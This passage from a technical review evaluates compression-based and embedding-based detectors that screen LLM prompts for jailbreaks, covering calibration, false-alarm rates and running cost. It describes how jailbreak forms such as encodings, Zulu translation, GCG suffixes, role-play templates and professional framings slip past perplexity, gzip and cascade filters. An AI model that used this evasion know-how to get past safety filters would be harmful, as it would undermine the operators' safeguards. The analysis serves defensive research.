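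Nobody has published compression scores for Young's new prompts, many of which present a suspect aim as professional work. The results on edited reviews and new news topics suggest that gzip would miss most of them. This is a serious limitation, because Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell sharply on these prompts.

Someone who knows how a detector computes its score can also write a prompt that gets an ordinary one.

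### Code and other languages

Code and minority languages are the most likely sources of false alarms. If the reference set contains no code, almost any program will look unfamiliar, because the compressor has no examples of its keywords, brackets and indentation. Adding code to the reference set fixes this, but it also makes a harmful request inside a program look more familiar.

A prompt in another language shares few long strings with an English reference set. A non-Latin script alone also tends to raise a score in bits per character, because UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Russian or Arabic letter, and usually three for a Chinese or Hindi character. Dividing by bytes instead of characters removes part of this effect, and comparing each prompt only with ordinary prompts in the same language would remove more. Both remedies are inferences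 from how gzip works.

Language models assign higher probability to text in languages that are common in their training data, so *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity as a measure of unfamiliarity. For the open model OLMo, it reports a strong correlation between a statement's perplexity and how often its word sequences occur in the training data.

Yang and colleagues used translation into Zulu as one of their attacks. A detector that flags harmful requests in Zulu will probably flag Zulu recipes too. The flag is in a sense correct, because the filter may well be unreliable in Zulu, but Zulu speakers get slower or worse service. The danger is greater in a system like AdaptiveGuard, which then trains its filter on the flagged prompts. Every prompt used for this training in the experiment was a real jailbreak, but in ordinary traffic, an operator who labelled all flagged prompts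 "unsafe" could teach the filter to block Zulu.

Harmless prompts also change over time and differ between groups of users. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) examines this natural variation in 192 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar prompts, using measures that include perplexity and distances between embeddings.

### AI-written prompts

Two studies from 2026 used gzip to compare human and AI-written text and got conflicting results. Both measured the compression ratio, which is compressed size divided by original size, so a higher ratio means the text compresses less well. Creanga and Dinu found an average ratio of 0.587 for AI-written text and 0.541 for human text. Hadad and colleagues found that AI-written text had a lower ratio than human text in long texts but a slightly higher one in social media posts.

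| Texts | AI models | Which compresses better |
|---|---|---|
| Creanga and Dinu: 200 texts, including encyclopedia articles, abstracts and online posts | Mostly BLOOMZ, an older model | Human text |
| Hadad and colleagues: 1,000 human and 1,000 AI-written texts of 466 to 489 words | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 models | AI text |
| Hadad and colleagues: 20,000 posts from Reddit and 20,000 from Moltbook, a network of AI agents | Various agents | Human text, slightly |

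Length probably explains part of the disagreement. Creanga and Dinu do not report matching their texts by length. Their human texts contained 62 verbs on average and their machine texts 50, so the machine texts were probably shorter, and short texts contain less repetition for gzip to compress. Hadad and colleagues, who did match lengths, found that the ratio for AI text kept falling after about 20 sentences, while the ratio for human text levelled off. The older model and the different kinds of text may account for the rest of the disagreement.

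Most prompts are much shorter than 20 sentences, so the results for long texts are a poor guide to them. The results for social media posts, where the difference was small, are a better guide. But if the gap that Creanga and Dinu found did apply to prompts, a threshold that flags about 2% of human texts would flag about 36% of machine texts, assuming that the ratios follow bell curves with the spreads they report.

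The machine texts were harder to compress than the human ones but easier to predict. GPT-2's average perplexity was 30.2 on the machine texts and 40.0 on the human ones, so a detector based on perplexity would rate the machine texts as more familiar. Creanga and Dinu suggest that language models choose likely continuations but use a wider vocabulary than people do. If an operator subtracts the gzip length from the language model's code length, both differences make AI-written text look more familiar.

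These ratios describe each text alone, and comparing the texts with a reference set could reverse the result. For example, language models wrote many of the prompts in Qwen3Guard's training data, so prompts that people write may be the unfamiliar ones when compared with a reference set like that.

The problem also occurs in detectors that don't use compression. At its default threshold, the trained detector that Creanga and Dinu tested labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written, apparently because of their formal style.

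### Detectors that compare embeddings

Detectors that compare embeddings instead of wording might catch the semantic shifts that a compressor misses. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao, 2025) found that embedding quality largely determines how well such detectors work, and that simple methods such as nearest neighbours do as well as deep learning. However, *TAD-Bench* (2025) reports that these detectors struggle with anomalies that depend on context, but not with cases such as spam full of gibberish.

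**AdaptiveGuard** uses a version of GPT-2 that Yang and colleagues trained to label prompts safe or unsafe. It measures how far a prompt's embedding is from the centre of each class, adjusting for how widely the familiar prompts spread in each direction, and flags the prompt if it is far from both. Yang and colleagues tested it on 954 ordinary prompts and 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types, including ciphers, Zulu, code and role-play. It caught about 95% of the jailbreaks, and its F1 score was 96.1%. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts.

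Two features of the training probably made the task easier. The researchers trained the model to separate 17,176 jailbreak examples from ordinary prompts, so it had seen many attacks, though not necessarily these ten types. They also removed every ordinary training prompt of 100 characters or more, to match the short questions users ask a toll-road assistant. Role-play templates are usually far longer than that, so the detector may have learned to flag long prompts. Since every unfamiliar prompt in the test was an attack, the 96.1% result doesn't show how the detector handles harmless unfamiliar prompts.

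Trust The Typical (T3) learns only from safe prompts and has been tested more widely, on 18 benchmarks. Ganguly and colleagues also tested nearest-neighbour distance between embeddings, the method most similar to an NCD-based detector. The table shows AUROCs for six collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks, using the version of T3 that fits a mixture of bell curves to the safe data.

| Harmful prompts | Nearest neighbours | T3 | Harmful prompts that T3 misses |
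|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.425 | 0.968 | 16% |
| BeaverTails | 0.221 | 0.728 | 78% |
| HarmBench | 0.560 | 0.758 | 67% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.672 | 0.759 | 54% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.379 | 0.828 | 59% |
| XSTest | 0.450 | 0.679 | 81% |

The figures in the last column appear to be the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it accepts 95% of safe ones. Ganguly and colleagues instead describe them as the share of safe prompts that T3 wrongly flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones, but the figures correspond to whole numbers of harmful prompts. On the benchmark OR-Bench, for example, the published 22.17% equals 133 of the 600 harmful prompts, and no whole number of the 1,500 safe prompts gives that percentage.

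T3 also has an advantage over detectors of single prompts because it uses the other prompts in the test. For two of its four measurements, it draws the smallest ball around the new prompt that contains its nearest neighbours among those other prompts, then checks for reference prompts inside the ball. If the test contains many similar attacks, the ball around each one is small and contains few reference prompts. A lone attack in ordinary traffic would have a larger ball and might look more normal. When Ganguly and colleagues removed these two measurements, the share of harmful prompts missed on four test sets rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%.

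*PROOD* (Tint, 2025) checks the AI system's response as well as the prompt. It reports that this raised F1 by up to 6.3 points over earlier methods, from 0.871 to 0.934, on three benchmarks including OR-Bench and AdvBench. The response can reveal the request hidden in a disguised prompt, since a model that decodes a Base64 request may answer it in plain English. A compressor could score responses in the same way, though nobody seems to have tried it on this task. The drawback is that the system has to generate a response before the check can run.

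### Are harmful prompts unfamiliar by definition?

Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts are "by definition" out-of-distribution, because they must deviate from natural language to work. If that were true, a good detector of unfamiliar prompts would also be a good safety filter.

The claim fits encoded prompts and GCG suffixes, but T3's results contradict it as a general rule. On four of the six collections above, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC below 0.5, so harmful prompts tended to lie closer to the safe reference prompts than new safe prompts did. This is probably because many harmful requests are short, plain instructions, like the safe examples. Ganguly and colleagues also report that no method did much better than guessing on pairs of responses from the HH-RLHF dataset, where the better and worse response may differ by a single word.

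The paper's best evidence for the claim is a test on HILL, a method that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98, even though the prompts look like ordinary requests for an explanation. But the test used only 46 of these prompts, all from this one attack method, and the safe prompts came from another dataset, so T3 may have detected HILL's phrasing.

New attacks can also be close to old ones. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to detect when a stream of attack prompts switches to a method the defender has never seen. Their detector takes the target model's internal representation of each prompt and measures its distance from each known attack method. It raises an alarm only if the last ten prompts fit no known method on three checks in a row. Even with several prompts to judge from, it detected only 45.8%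 of the unseen methods. A second version, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected 64.8%.

Whether a prompt is unfamiliar also depends on the reference set, which should include harmful prompts if the filter's training data did. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tests small jailbreak classifiers whose training data include collections of elaborate jailbreaks. The unfamiliar prompts come from benchmarks such as AdvBench, which consists of direct harmful requests, so a plain harmful request is unfamiliar to these classifiers.

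### Detecting the source instead of the novelty

Most of these tests take familiar and unfamiliar prompts from different datasets. Datasets differ in many ways, including text length, punctuation and topic, so a detector can score well by recognising where a prompt came from. To measure how easy this is, Arora and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts from both datasets in each of their 12 background pairs. It separated every pair with an AUROC of at least 0.967.

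In safety data, a prompt's source often reveals its label. Fomin merged two of the 18 datasets and counted six with only malicious prompts, five with only benign ones and six with both. A classifier that recognises one of the eleven single-label datasets can label its prompts correctly from their source alone. This can't fully explain poor generalisation, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five of the mixed datasets when Fomin held them out of training.

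T3's results on code and foreign languages are especially hard to interpret. It scored above 0.995 on harmful prompts about code and between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic prompts in 14 languages. In both tests, all the unfamiliar prompts were harmful and the safe ones came from general collections of instructions. A detector that flagged every programming question, or everything in Japanese, could have scored just as well. Ruling this out would require adding harmless programming questions and harmless Japanese prompts to the tests.

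Ganguly and colleagues took the safe half of their WildGuardMix test from their usual sources, though using WildGuardMix's own harmless prompts would have been fairer. For OR-Bench, the reference set, the safe test prompts and the harmful ones all came from the same benchmark, and T3's two versions scored 0.911 and 0.934. This is the best evidence that T3 detects more than a prompt's source. DuoGuard, a conventional filter, did about as well, with 0.931.

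The choice of test data can matter more than the choice of detector. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this for images in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, with some benchmarks trivial and others practically impossible. An AUROC for a compression-based detector would therefore mean little without a breakdown by kind of input, so the table gives the expected results for each kind. "Measured" means that someone has tested the score on that kind of text, though not always on prompts.

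| Input | Gzip with a reference set | Tokenizer or language model |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded text | Should catch most encodings (inferred) | Characters per token catches nearly all encoded English (measured) |
| Random-looking strings | Should catch long ones (inferred) | Perplexity catches nearly all GCG suffixes (measured) |
| Heavy repetition | Bits per character should miss it, but the ratio of added bytes to bytes alone should catch it (inferred) | Perplexity rates it more familiar than ordinary text (measured) |
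| Code | Should flag harmless and harmful code alike if the reference set has none (inferred) | NVIDIA warns of more false alarms but gives no rate |
| Other languages and scripts | Should flag harmless and harmful prompts alike if the reference set has none (inferred) | Ordinary Chinese and Arabic look like encoded English by characters per token (measured) |
| Long role-play templates | Should miss new ones by bits per character (inferred) | NVIDIA's check for long, predictable text catches 31% of jailbreaks (measured) |
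| Short odd passage in ordinary text | Should miss it when averaging over the prompt (inferred) | Average perplexity misses short phrases, but windows catch gibberish (measured) |
| Fluent English with a new framing | Should miss most (inferred) | Perplexity is close to guessing on lightly edited reviews (measured) |
| Harmless AI-written prompts | Could go either way, depending on length and the reference set (inferred) | GPT-2 finds machine text more predictable than human text (measured) |

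## Thresholds, false alarms and running cost

The operator's threshold determines how many harmless prompts the detector flags. This usually matters more than compression time, because a person or another system has to handle every flag.

### From a score to a flag

An operator can set the threshold from ordinary prompts alone, by holding some in-distribution prompts back from the reference set, scoring them, and picking a high quantile, such as the score that only 1% of them exceed. Prompts from the reference set would not work, because the compressor can copy them almost whole. Their scores would be close to zero, so the threshold would flag nearly every new prompt. Held-out prompts that closely resemble reference prompts cause a milder form of the same problem. The Qwen team, for example, generated many training prompts from seed examples, so prompts from one seed should either all be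 held out or all stay in the reference set.

A conformal p-value expresses the same rule as a probability. With n held-out prompts,

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out prompts that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 999 held-out prompts score at least as high as a prompt x, its p-value is (4 + 1)/1,000 = 0.005, and an operator who flags every prompt with a p-value of 0.01 or less flags x. An ordinary prompt from the same source as the held-out ones is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it lands in the top ten and is flagged 1% of the time. This holds for any scoring method, so a poor compressor catches fewer unfamiliar prompts but does not raise the false positive rate.

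The 1% false positive rate is an average over all the held-out sets the operator might have drawn. With 999 prompts, the true rate for any one set usually lies between 0.5% and 1.7%, and with 10,000 it lies between 0.8% and 1.2%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false positive rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 held-out prompts, and many more to be reliable. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of attacks on web servers, set a threshold to pass 5% of harmless calibration requests on for closer inspection, and the threshold then passed on 4.2% to 5.5% of new harmless requests.

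Some perplexity filters set their threshold at the highest score in a calibration set instead of at a quantile. This is riskier because the maximum depends on a single prompt, so one strange example in the calibration data can disable the filter. In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request in JailbreakBench, and their filter let through 62% of GCG attacks and almost all attacks of eight other types. Jain and colleagues had used the same rule with AdvBench, and their filter let through at most 1% of GCG attacks. The two tests also differ in other ways, so the calibration data may not explain the whole gap.

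An operator who runs several checks has to divide the allowed false-positive rate among them. A two-sided test with a 1% limit can allow 0.5% for unusually high scores and 0.5% for unusually low ones. If a detector scores prompts in short windows, the operator should set the threshold from the highest window score of each held-out prompt. With a threshold set from individual window scores, a prompt with 40 windows would have 40 chances of a false alarm.

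### Length, language and drift

A detector with an overall false positive rate of 1% can flag some groups of ordinary prompts far more often than others. For example, if 95% of ordinary prompts are in English, a detector that flags 0.2% of those and 16% of all others has an overall rate of about 1%. Setting a separate threshold for each combination of language and length range makes the rates more even, but each group then needs its own held-out prompts. Ten languages and five length ranges make 50 groups, which would require about 50,000 prompts at 999 per group.

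Separate thresholds can also make the detector miss inputs it is meant to flag. If the filter's training data contained no Zulu, every Zulu prompt would be out of distribution, but a threshold set on ordinary Zulu prompts would flag only 1% of them. Separate thresholds therefore make sense only for groups the training data covers. For a language it doesn't cover, the operator already knows the prompts are out of distribution and should test the filter on them directly.

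A threshold set to flag 1% of held-out training prompts may flag far more than 1% of live traffic, because real users may write differently. Resetting the threshold on recent traffic brings the flag rate back to 1%, but it also makes any drift away from the training data look normal. One solution is to use the recent threshold to decide which prompts get a further check, and to keep counting how many prompts exceed the original one. With 10,000 prompts a day and an original rate of 1%, the count should be about 100, give or take 20. A lasting rise to 150 would be a reason to test the filter on recent prompts and perhaps retrain it.

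Recent traffic can also contain attacks. If an attack campaign makes up 2% of the calibration prompts and has the highest scores, a threshold that flags the top 1% misses half of the campaign. Before setting the threshold, the operator should remove known attacks and check a sample of the highest-scoring prompts by hand. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend recalibrating their entropy detector periodically and auditing its false positive rate by language and subject.

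### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose an operator screens 1,000,000 prompts, 0.1% of which the detector should flag. The detector catches 95% of these and has a false positive rate of 1%.

- Of the 1,000 prompts sought, it flags 950.
- Of the 999,000 others, it flags 9,990.
- It raises 10,940 flags in total, and 950/10,940, or about 9%, are right.

Ordinary prompts are so much more common that even a small share of them outnumbers the prompts sought. To make half of the flags right, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.095% while still catching 95%. The table gives the share of correct flags for other rates, always assuming that the detector catches 95%:

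| Share of prompts sought | 5% false positive rate | 1% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 5% | 50% | 83% | 98% |

Alshaalan and Rodrigues cite estimates that 3% to 10% of inputs in real logs are toxic or unsafe, which would be close to the rate in the bottom row. But those estimates cover all unsafe inputs, including obvious ones that a filter already recognises. A detector of unfamiliar prompts is useful for prompts that the filter misjudges because they are unfamiliar, and these are probably much rarer.

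Published detectors often do worse than the one in the example. Ganguly and colleagues' embedding detector, T3, apparently caught 84% of AdvBench's harmful requests when set to flag 5% of safe prompts. In the example, that would mean about 840 true flags and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% of flags would be correct. Plain nearest-neighbour distance between embeddings caught none of the AdvBench requests at the same false positive rate. A detector aimed at one kind of attack can do much better. NVIDIA's perplexity check caught 49 of 50 GCG prompts with a false positive rate of 0.04%, so if 0.1% of prompts were GCG attacks, about 70% of its flags would be correct.

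### What a flag should trigger

Blocking every flagged prompt in the example would refuse 9,990 ordinary prompts in a million. *Exstill* (2026) reports that a system Anthropic tested for a month on real traffic refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or 500 in a million. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares safety filters at a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A detector's 1% false positive rate is 10 to 20 times too high by these standards.

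Sending flagged prompts to a stronger filter is more promising, since that filter has to judge only 1.1% of the traffic. If it recognised 90% of the prompts sought and wrongly refused 5% of the others, the system would stop 855 of the prompts sought and wrongly refuse about 500 others, which is close to Anthropic's rate. Both percentages are invented, and the 5% may be optimistic because flagged prompts are unusual and a stronger filter may also find them difficult. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, one defence wrongly flagged 22% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench, which collects harmless requests that look harmful. A filter may do better if it sees the AI system's response as well as the prompt. WildGuard's false positive rate on OR-Bench fell from above 10% to below 5% when it also saw the response.

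Having a person review all 10,940 flags would take about 91 hours at 30 seconds each. Reviewing a random sample of 500 takes about four hours and should turn up around 43 of the prompts the operator is looking for, enough to reveal a new type of attack if many of them follow the same template. Logging takes even less effort and does not affect users, so it is a sensible first step for an operator who does not yet know the detector's real false positive rate.

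It is much riskier to let the detector decide which prompts skip the safety filter. *Exstill* points out that the strong classifier in such a cascade sees only what the cheap first stage forwards. *Escalate or Close* measured the resulting losses on web requests, using a language model called Jev as the strong stage. On its own, Jev caught 99% of path traversal attacks, which try to reach files outside a website's folders, even though this type of attack was absent from training. When a cheap first stage forwarded only the most suspicious 20% of traffic to Jev, the share depended heavily on that stage:

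| First stage | Traversal attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Model that uses short sequences of text (n-grams) | 19% |
| ModernBERT, a small language model | 79% |
| Rules that score how unusual a request is | 97% |

The rules were trained without any attacks, so they were not tied to known types, which is encouraging for detectors that learn only from ordinary data. But because of these rules, the system caught only 29% of attacks that bypass a login and 73% of recent exploits, compared with 98% of those exploits for Jev alone. The rules gave most of the login attacks a score of zero, as they did most harmless traffic. A compressor could miss harmful prompts in everyday English in the same way, so the ordinary filter should still check every prompt the compressor doesn't flag.

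### Compressor calls and bytes

Hurwitz and colleagues compare compression methods by how many compressor calls they make and how much text each call processes. The table gives the same counts for a detector with 1,000 stored prompts and one new prompt, all 200 bytes long, assuming the detector has already stored everything that does not depend on the new prompt.

| Design | Compressor calls | Bytes per call | Total bytes |
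|---|---|---|---|
| NCD to every stored prompt | 1,001 | 400, and 200 for the new prompt alone | 400,200 |
| Conditional code length, one joined text | 1 | 200,200 | 200,200 |
| Conditional code length, seven groups | 7 | About 28,800 | 201,400 |
| Trained dictionary | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| LZJD | 1 partial pass, then 1,000 set comparisons | 200 | 200 |

Computing conditional code length takes much less work if the compressor can resume from a saved state. Hurwitz and colleagues note that a compressor's state after reading a given text doesn't depend on what comes next. The detector can therefore process the reference text once, save the state, and continue from a copy for each new prompt. Python's zlib module allows this, so each prompt requires only copying the state and compressing 200 new bytes.

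Meyers and colleagues roughly halved the running time of NCD by computing the distance between each pair of training texts in only one order. This does not speed up a detector, which already compares a new prompt with each stored prompt only once.

Hurwitz and colleagues also timed their classifiers on one core of an Apple M1 Max, a laptop processor. Classifying a news article took 0.23 ms with 1,000 training texts and 1.22 ms with the full AG News training set. At the slower speed, one core could process a million articles in about 20 minutes. The full set has roughly 28 million characters, far too many to compress again in 1.22 ms, so the method must have used trained dictionaries or saved states.

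Classifying an Android app with the full malware set took 282 ms, about 230 times as long as classifying a news article. With a saved state, the compressor does not have to reread the reference data, but it still has to read the whole new file, and apps are much larger than news articles. Very long prompts, such as those with attached documents, would also take longer.

The only NCD timing for news is 0.96 ms with four stored articles, or 0.24 ms per comparison. At that rate, comparing a prompt with 1,000 stored prompts would take about a quarter of a second. On images, NCD with 1,000 stored examples took 228 ms. These timings are for the most accurate settings, so the compressor may differ between them. They also measure classification, not detection. A detector with one joined reference text should take less time than a classifier that compresses each article once per topic.

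### Compared with guard models and embeddings

Safety filters that are language models, often called guard models, take much longer than compression. On an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, Alshaalan and Rodrigues measured 0.55 seconds per prompt for the first version of Llama Guard and 0.51 seconds for the second. That is more than 400 times as long as compression with the full AG News set, and on far more expensive hardware.

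Ganguly and colleagues timed several filters on an H200, a newer GPU, which processed texts in batches:

| Filter | Batch of 8 (ms) | Per text, batch of 8 (ms) | Per text, batch of 64 (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard | 41 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| T3 (embeddings) | 69 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| PolyGuard | 256 | 32 | 5.8 |
| Llama Guard | 677 | 85 | Not available |
| MD-Judge | 1,105 | 138 | 24 |

In large batches, an embedding detector takes only about twice as long per text as compression on one processor core, although it needs a GPU. Batching and a smaller version of the model may explain why Llama Guard is so much faster here than in Alshaalan and Rodrigues' test. T3 can also run when the GPU would otherwise be idle. While a small language model generated 5,000 responses, checking the text every 20 tokens raised the total time from 38.0 to 40.3 seconds.

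Users may hardly notice the delay that a filter adds. Wang and colleagues measured how much each defence delayed the complete response on H800 GPUs. The delay was negligible for Llama Guard, for Meta's small classifier Prompt Guard and for a perplexity filter, and at most about half a second for most others. A filter that blocks a prompt can save time, because the AI system then doesn't write a response.

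The main saving is therefore in computing. *Escalate or Close* estimates that checking ten million web requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year with Jev and $614,000 with another model, Clef. That is about $25 and $168 per million requests. Renting a processor core usually costs a few cents an hour, so compressing a million short prompts should cost a cent or two.

If a guard model already checks every prompt, adding a compressor can reduce running costs only by limiting how often a second, stronger filter runs. If that filter takes 500 ms per prompt, running it on only the 1.1% of prompts that a detector flags takes about 5.5 ms per prompt on average, plus 1.2 ms for compression. Every extra percentage point of flagged prompts adds 5 ms, about four times the compressor's running time. A slower detector with fewer false alarms could therefore take less time overall.

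Some alternatives to compression cost almost nothing to run. One is counting characters per token. Another is a probe, a small classifier that reads the AI system's internal activations. According to *Exstill*, Anthropic's first generation of separate classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Its newer system, which uses a probe to choose what gets a closer check, adds roughly 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 resisted attacks almost as well as a separate classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

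Probes may compete with compression even on encoded prompts, where compression should do best. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes defended better than language models against attacks written in cipher. But a probe needs access to the model's activations, and usually labelled examples of attacks. Compression is most attractive to operators without that access, such as a company that uses someone else's model over the internet, or to anyone who wants to search a large archive of prompts without a GPU.

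### A test on the filter's own errors

A fairly small experiment could find out whether compressed length predicts a safety filter's errors:

1. Train a small open filter on labelled prompts, leaving out several types of harm and all disguised formats. The training set then serves as the reference set, so there is no doubt about what the filter has seen.
2. Collect new harmful and harmless requests from the same source, covering both familiar and omitted subjects. Put every request into several forms: plain English, Base64, another language, a role-play template and a professional framing.
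3. Score every prompt by gzip compression ratio, conditional code length, characters per token, perplexity and embedding distance. Add the share of words it has in common with the nearest reference prompt as a simple baseline.
4. Compare the filter's verdict on each prompt with labels from people, and record every error.
5. Measure how well each score ranks the errors above the correct verdicts.

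Every form contains both harmful and harmless requests from one source, so a detector cannot succeed just by recognising a dataset. Prompts still need to be matched for length and language. The experimenter could match them by length within each language, much as Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched theirs by perplexity.

The main result would be an AUROC that counts the filter's errors, rather than unfamiliar prompts, as positive cases. A detector might identify Base64 perfectly and still score 0.5 if the filter were equally accurate on encoded and ordinary prompts. The experimenter should report the AUROC separately for each form, since a high average could come entirely from encoded text. Missed harmful requests and wrongly refused harmless ones also need separate figures, because a detector may predict only one of these errors. With 200 errors and 2,000 correct verdicts, chance could move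 the AUROC by about 0.04 in either direction, so each form would need at least that many prompts.

The filter's own confidence is the most important baseline, since the filter already computes it. The experimenter could fit one model that predicts the filter's errors from confidence and length, and another that also uses the compression score, then compare them on new prompts. The compressor would add nothing if the second model did no better, or if characters per token predicted the errors equally well.

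A final check should use real traffic, where most prompts are harmless and errors are rare. The experimenter could flag the top 1% of prompts by each score and have people label 500 of the flagged prompts and 500 random ones. If the filter made errors on 10% of the flagged prompts and 1% of the random ones, a second check on flagged prompts would find ten times as many errors per prompt as a check on random ones.
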